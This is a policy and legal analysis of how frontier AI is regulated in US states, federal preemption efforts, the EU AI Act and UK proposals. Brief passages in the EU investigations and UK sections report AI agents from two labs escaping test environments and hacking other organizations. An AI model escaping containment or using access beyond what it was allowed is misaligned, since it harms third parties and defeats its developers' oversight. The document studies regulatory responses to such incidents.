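Most states split executive power among several people. Voters in 43 states elect the attorney general, so the governor can't dismiss the official who enforces many of the state's laws. California's constitution also protects the members of its Public Utilities Commission, which regulates private utilities. The governor appoints them for six-year terms, but only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote of each house, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption.

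Unlike Congress, state legislatures can sometimes appoint regulators. In *Marine Forests Society v. California Coastal Commission* (2005), the California Supreme Court upheld a commission that controls coastal development, although legislative leaders appointed two-thirds of its voting members. The legislature had given those members fixed terms, so its leaders could not fire them at will.

The federal Constitution still requires states to respect due process, so the objection in *Carter Coal* to letting businesses regulate their competitors applies to states as well. State constitutions may also limit delegation. But a state could give the members of an AI commission more job security than Congress now can.

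Enforcement of the FRONTIER Act would have some of this independence. State attorneys general who opted in could sue developers that broke the act's transparency or testing rules, and the president could not dismiss them. But a federal suit over the same violation would pause the state's suit, and only the US attorney general could enforce an emergency order.

### California's two designs

California came close to creating an independent threshold-setting body in 2024. SB 1047 would have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to state Senate confirmation, and legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. The governor's appointees would have needed specified backgrounds, including in the AI industry, open-source software, AI safety, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

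The state agency would have needed the board's approval before its regulations updating the compute thresholds took effect. The board would therefore have had binding authority, and a federal version with the same appointments would have been unconstitutional under *Buckley*. California's courts would probably have allowed the board after the Coastal Commission case, but no court ruled on the question because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and might miss dangerous smaller ones.

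A year later he signed SB 53, which has no such board. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and California's elected attorney general can seek penalties. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for developers that earn more than $500 million a year. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to change these definitions.

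The department only advises, because nothing changes until the legislature passes a new law. This arrangement rules out a delegation challenge and makes elected politicians responsible for the threshold. It is also slow, and the legislature can ignore the advice without giving reasons. These drawbacks matter less for SB 53 than they would for a law with a safety limit, because SB 53 does not stop anyone from releasing a model.

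### New York and the tester laws

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this safety limit and moved the law closer to California's.

The amended law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office collects developers' reports and can write rules to carry out the law. This gives New York a standing regulator, which SB 53 lacks, in a department that has long examined powerful companies. But the office does not have SB 1047's mix of appointees, and the governor chooses the department's head, subject to the state Senate's approval.

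Illinois has since passed a frontier law, SB 315, and Connecticut and Virginia have passed laws on independent AI verification. State officials could license testers without raising an Article II problem. If a state let a tester's refusal keep a model off the market, it would still be wise to have an official review the refusal, both for due process and because some state courts limit delegation to private groups more strictly than federal courts do.

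The White House can influence state laws without legal power over them, as it did in Utah. State Rep. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored a bill with the same 10^26 threshold, and a committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate.

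### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can override, or preempt, state law by statute, but it has so far refused to do so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, Republicans were trying again to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

The Trump administration then tried to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its three main steps. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July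 the FTC proposed a policy statement that a federal regulatory scheme preempts state AI laws that conflict with it.

None of these steps invalidates a state law. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue, but a judge must still find that the Constitution or a federal law overrides the state law. A policy statement has no legal force of its own either. But the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to make a state weaken its law. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Other states may reasonably wonder whether defending their own laws is worth the cost.

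The Great American AI Act draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports Fiefia's objection that "three years is a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, told the same panel that companies need one national standard and that conflicting state rules could drive some services out of states where compliance is too hard.

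The FRONTIER Act's preemption of state law, as introduced, has no time limit but covers less. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. They could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. A state program that licensed testers but let developers decide whether to hire one would probably still be allowed, because it would impose no obligation on developers.

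The word "new" in the preemption clause might leave existing duties under SB 53 in force, despite the sponsors' stated aim. Preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, at least a year before large developers had to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements are ready.

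Raising the federal threshold could also leave some models with no regulator. The clause covers every company that builds an AI model, including those too small for the federal rules. A state might escape the clause on transparency and audits because the bill defines "catastrophic risk" as something only a frontier model can cause. But the part on incident reporting covers safety incidents involving any "AI model." If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations escaped its developer's control, the bill would not require a report to the federal government and might stop California from requiring one.

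Trahan has instead proposed a federal floor, which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. She released a summary of her revised bill on November 19 but had not released the text by the end of the month. A floor would fix most of the gaps, but someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective. For example, a state might require faster incident reports than federal law does but weaker audits. Congress could leave that decision to the courts, but developers may then wait years for an answer. It could also give the decision to the under secretary, whom the commerce secretary can dismiss at will.

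## The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on frontier developers since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. EU law has no rule like the one in *Slaughter*, so it can give regulators very secure jobs. However, it limits how much discretion legislators may give a specialized agency. The UK Parliament is not bound by a rule like *Slaughter* or by the EU's limits on delegation, but Britain's main AI testing body has no binding powers.

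### The 10^25 presumption

The AI Act calls a frontier model a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk." The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities," which the law presumes once the model's training computation exceeds 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53.

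A developer whose model crosses this coverage threshold must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays covered, so the developer bears the burden of proof.

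The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of larger models. In published answers, it lists capability tests, the number of users and access to tools among the criteria. A developer that disagrees must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons. The FRONTIER Act gives its under secretary no comparable power over a single model.

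### Changing the figure

The Commission changes the threshold by delegated act, a regulation that the EU's legislators have authorized it to make. Article 51 requires it to do so when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make the figure outdated. Unlike the under secretary in the FRONTIER Act, the Commission can lower the figure as well as raise it. It can also add capability benchmarks and, according to its published answers, introduce further thresholds.

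Article 97 sets out the political checks. Before adopting a change, the Commission must consult experts chosen by the member states. Either the European Parliament or the Council, where national ministers sit, can then block the change within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. Congress could not copy this arrangement, because the US Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983.

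Under the EU treaties, a delegated act may change only the "non-essential elements" of a law. This limit resembles the American nondelegation doctrine but has more force in practice. In 2012 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, applied the same principle to annul a Council decision on patrols at sea borders, because the decision involved political choices that belonged to the legislature. The Commission could probably update a number that legislators expected it to update, but it almost certainly could not turn that number into a ban on training.

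### Restricting a model

The EU AI Act sets no general safety limit for general-purpose models. Instead, Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Despite the word "request", a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

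The Commission may ask for risk-reducing measures only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern." Oddly, the clause on withdrawing a model, where the stakes are highest, requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate." A court would probably fill this gap by applying the EU's general principle of proportionality, which forbids measures harsher than their purpose requires, but nobody has yet tested this.

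The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding in return for closing the case. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, it can also review every other Commission decision under the Act. A lawsuit does not suspend a decision unless the court orders a suspension.

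Amendments that took effect in July 2026 added powers over AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots rather than the models underneath them. *Article 75* gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own model. According to the text of *Article 75a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its officials can enter business premises, copy records and seal offices. They can also take a product off the market, but only for breaking the Act's rules on systems. If a chatbot followed those rules but ran on a model with alarming abilities, the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead.

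### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Some questions were about missing summaries of training data. Others, sent to developers the Commission has not named, were about security, outside testing and monitoring after release, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

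In October the Commission began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken out of test environments during the summer and hacked other organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

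That reading is hard to defend, because attacking a company is not the same as offering it a product. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports another theory from people familiar with the Commission's plans, that the escapes could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. This theory may work better against a developer that already sells a closely related model in Europe, because its duty to assess risks has already begun. The Commission reportedly plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, but officially it has only asked questions.

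If the courts side with the developers, the Commission's powers will begin when a model is released. The Commission might learn of a large training run in advance through the notification rule, but it could not stop the run or prevent a developer from using a dangerous model internally.

### The AI Office is part of the Commission

The AI Office has no legal identity separate from the European Commission. The AI Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and provides that every reference to the office means the Commission. The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and must entrust that work to the office, according to DATUREX's *Art. 88 AI Act*. In June, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

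The European Commission, which sets the EU's thresholds, is more independent of some political actors than of others. The treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, but those governments nominate them, and the European Parliament can remove the entire Commission by a two-thirds vote. The commissioner responsible for AI, Henna Virkkunen, is a politician.

The European Commission enforces the EU's AI rules and also negotiates trade with Washington. Bloomberg notes that the EU's investigations could escalate tensions with the United States, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. An AI Office engineer who wanted to pull an American model off the European market would need support from commissioners, who would have to consider the tariffs that might follow.

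### The Scientific Panel's alerts

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The Commission describes the panel as an "expert advisory body". Its 60 members serve renewable 24-month terms and chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is also a member.

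Zenner (2025) wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that member states had to approve the panel's rules and used this power to demand quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply a specialist in frontier AI. All 27 member states eventually got at least one seat, and 50 of the 60 members come from the EU or four associated countries. The Commission's November list also includes Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor whom the AI Office had already appointed as its lead scientific adviser. He therefore advises the office both as its own appointee and as a member of a panel that is supposed to be independent of it.

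The panel's main formal tool is the "qualified alert." According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a simple majority of members must approve each alert. *Article 90* allows an alert when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk to the EU or qualifies as a systemic-risk model. The alert must name a contact at the developer and give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

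After the panel issues an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers to demand documents, test the model or request measures, once it has informed a board of member-state representatives, but it does not have to act. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations." This sounds firmer, but a recital cannot create a duty that the article leaves out. The panel also depends on the Commission to get information from developers. If a third of its members want such information, they can ask the AI Office to request it, and the office can refuse.

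When a national authority suspects that a company has broken the rules on AI systems, Article 75 requires the AI Office to reply within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act. The Scientific Panel has no equivalent right, even though its alerts concern the most dangerous models. Extending the four-month rule to these alerts would make them harder to ignore while leaving the decision with the Commission.

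The Commission must explain itself more fully if it acts against expert advice. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the court upheld an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the EU's scientific committee had seen no immediate risk. It held that EU institutions may reject an expert opinion if they give reasons on a scientific level "at least commensurate" with that of the opinion. The court added that experts do not have the final say because "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority."

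On that reasoning, a developer could make good use of a panel opinion that its model was safe. Someone who wanted the Commission to follow up an alert would have a much harder time, because courts rarely let outsiders force the Commission to open a case. The panel can still influence the AI Office, which, according to Punto Informatico, followed the panel's advice in sending the October questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

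### How much an EU agency may decide

EU legislators could instead create a separate agency with the power to set limits. The classic obstacle is *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958). The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, charged steelmakers for the scrap they bought and used the money to subsidize expensive imported scrap. Its executive, the High Authority, let two private-law bodies run the scheme. Meroni, an Italian steel company, contested its bill.

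The Court of Justice ruled for Meroni. The Brussels bodies did not have to give reasons for their decisions or defend them in court, so they had more freedom than the High Authority, which had given them their powers and had to do both. They also had wide discretion over how the scheme worked. The Court held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, because delegating broad policy choices brings about an "actual transfer of responsibility."

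More recent judgments allow agencies more discretion. In 2012 the EU authorized its securities regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), to ban short selling in emergencies. Short sellers sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The UK, then a member, argued that this power broke the *Meroni* rule. In *United Kingdom v. Parliament and Council* (2014) the Court disagreed, because legislators had listed the conditions for a ban, ESMA had to consult other authorities, its measures were temporary, and courts could review them.

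An EU agency could therefore probably stop a model that met conditions written into the law, such as a specified ability to attack power grids. It probably could not decide how much danger the public should accept. Whether it could choose the test for hacking ability is harder to say, because that choice is partly technical and partly a matter of policy.

Another option is for the agency to write the decision and the Commission to endorse it. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, adopted a scheme that wiped out the shareholders' stakes in Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, and sold the bank to a rival for one euro. The Commission endorsed the scheme the same day. Investors sued the board, but in *Commission v. Single Resolution Board* (2024) the Court of Justice held that they should have challenged the Commission's endorsement instead, because the scheme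 involved discretionary choices and became binding only through that endorsement.

A developer whose model an EU agency had ruled against would have to sue the Commission too, generally within two months. The Commission could not avoid responsibility by saying that it had only signed what the experts wrote. But it might still sign quickly. The banking law gives it 24 hours, which is hardly enough to examine a bank's books independently, let alone the inner workings of a frontier model. As with the FCC and its private forecaster, the law makes an official responsible for the decision but does not ensure that the official considers it carefully.

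### Regulators that ministers may not instruct

EU law sometimes requires more independence than American law now allows. A 1995 directive required member states to let data protection authorities act with "complete independence." Germany placed the authorities that supervised private companies under the oversight of its state governments, and argued that democracy required ministers to be accountable for them. In *Commission v. Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice found that Germany had broken the directive. The court held that the mere risk of political influence was enough for a breach, because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to please the government.

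The Court considered this compatible with democracy because Parliament could define the authorities' powers, appoint their leaders and demand reports, and judges could review what they did. In 2014 it also ruled against Hungary for ending a data protection supervisor's term early. Under current EU law, a member of such an authority can be dismissed mid-term only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions for the job.

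These regulators can ban a company from processing personal data and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. In March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about a month. After *Slaughter*, Congress could not protect the leaders of a federal body with such enforcement powers from dismissal by the president.

Energy law is an even closer parallel to threshold-setting. Germany's federal government used to set the methods for calculating what companies pay to use gas and electricity networks. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that EU law reserved those decisions for an independent energy regulator. It again rejected the argument that only ministers have enough democratic legitimacy to make such decisions.

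The treaties single out data protection for independent supervision. Nothing obliges the EU to treat AI the same way, but legislators could choose to. They could make the jobs of a European AI agency's members as secure as those of data protection authorities' members, although under *Meroni* the agency could decide less. In the United States, roughly the reverse is true, as agency members have less secure jobs but can decide more.

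### Standards written by private bodies

Companies can meet many of the AI Act's requirements by following a technical standard. Private associations write these standards, which gain legal effect in four steps:

1. The Commission asks a European standards organization, such as CEN or CENELEC, for a standard on a subject that the law covers.
2. Committees of experts, many of them from industry, write a draft, and national standards bodies vote on it.
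3. The Commission checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. The law then presumes that a company following the standard complies with the matching requirements of the Act.

A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but few will want to, because the presumption saves them from arguing with the regulator over every detail. The Court of Justice recognized this practical force in *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016). It held that such standards are part of EU law, even though private associations write them, because the Commission requests them, supervises the process and publishes the references. In a 2024 case about toy safety, it added that the public had a right to see such standards.

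This procedure would address much of what worries American courts about private rulemaking, because a public official must act before a standard, or a new edition of it, takes legal effect. Its weak point is that the Commission may have too little expertise to justify rejecting a standard from a committee drawn largely from frontier developers.

Until a European standard exists for frontier models, developers can rely on a code of practice that outside experts drafted with the Commission's support. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Under the code, each developer defines the level of risk it considers acceptable and explains its choice. The Commission decides which models the EU's rules cover, but developers set the initial safety limits, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. The Commission can challenge a limit it finds too lenient, and when it sets a fine, it must consider the commitments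 the company made under the code.

### Parliament's free hand in the UK

The UK has no constitutional text that a court could use to strike down an Act of Parliament, so Parliament could create an AI commission, protect its members from dismissal, fund it by a levy, and let it set and change safety limits. Judges can still cancel a minister's regulation or a regulator's decision that goes beyond what an Act permits.

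The United Kingdom has done much the same for other sensitive technologies. Under a 1990 law, anyone who wants to do research on human embryos needs a license from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which operates at arm's length from ministers. Parliament set the best-known limit, which forbids researchers to keep an embryo for more than 14 days, and left the authority to decide on individual projects. A frontier AI law could divide the work in the same way, although a compute threshold would become outdated much sooner than a 14-day limit. Parliament would therefore probably let ministers or the regulator change the threshold by secondary legislation, which Parliament can usually reject but not amend.

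This freedom also makes a regulator's independence easy to remove. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually change the law that protects a regulator, and it can often influence the regulator without doing so. In January 2025 ministers replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's antitrust regulator, because they wanted more emphasis on economic growth. The authority kept all of its legal powers, but its staff almost certainly understood that ministers wanted its priorities to change.

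### The case for keeping the AI Security Institute out of regulation

The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, tests frontier models and studies their risks. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory power to demand access to a model, set a threshold or block a release, so it relies on developers to give it access voluntarily.

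The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argued that the UK's AI Safety Institute should have its own legal basis but should not regulate. It proposed a technical body with operational freedom and "limited political control" that would develop tests, promote international standards and help outside assessors check developers. The paper warned that if the AI Safety Institute could also punish developers, it would lose the trust that lets it work closely with industry.

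The paper's model was the National Data Guardian, an official who issues guidance on health data independently of the health department and leaves enforcement to another regulator. The paper also cited the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning. The government had meant to make the center independent but never did, and the paper argued that this had made it less effective.

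The argument for separating testing from enforcement is sound but incomplete. Developers are more likely to show their worst test results to scientists than to inspectors, and testers who do not issue fines have less reason to defend earlier decisions. But a developer can end voluntary access whenever it wants, so the separation works only if another body can compel access and act on the findings. The UK has given nobody that job for frontier models. The Tony Blair Institute recognised this gap and thought that a new regulator might eventually be necessary and that ministers could hold interim powers. It wanted expert authorities to set technical details such as thresholds, rather than having them fixed in an Act.

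One of the paper's premises in 2024 was that the cyber and biological risks of existing models were too limited to justify restrictive rules. That premise now holds up poorly, since two years later AI agents were breaking into real organizations during tests.

### The case for a licensing regulator

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wants to turn the same institute into a regulator. The undated brief ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* argues that voluntary commitments are no match for a technology that could cause human extinction. It proposes three licenses:

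- A training license for models above 10^25 operations, which would require plans to reduce risks and shut the system down.
- A compute license for data centers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second, which would have to know who their customers are.
- An application license for products built on a licensed model, with automatic approval unless they made it significantly more capable.

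An AI Security Board, advised by scientists, would set the thresholds and could order a model shut down. Some abilities would be illegal in a model of any size, including surpassing human intelligence in general tasks and escaping from a test environment.

A regulator with these powers would fix the main defect of voluntary testing, because a developer could not train a large model in Britain and then decline to cooperate. It could also act before release, which the Commission may be unable to do. UK law would allow all of this, but the details need work. A data center at the licensing threshold would need more than three years at full speed to complete one training run of 10^25 operations. About 100 Nvidia H100 chips would nominally reach the licensing threshold, so the license could cover universities and small cloud companies that pose little danger. The brief also says that AI systems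 should not improve or develop other AI systems, which could outlaw ordinary coding assistants.

ControlAI calls the regulator independent but places it under the science department, and does not say who would appoint the board or who could dismiss it. A British license also could not stop a training run in Texas. The regulator could at most keep the finished model from British customers, which would give it real influence over a developer only if other countries did the same.

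Neither the UK government's planned AI bill nor a private member's bill in the House of Lords has become law. After winning the 2024 election, the Labour government promised to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. That September, the Tony Blair Institute summarized media reports of a bill that would make companies' voluntary commitments binding and move the AI Safety Institute out of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In March 2025, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced his bill to create an AI Authority, but such bills rarely become law without the government's support.
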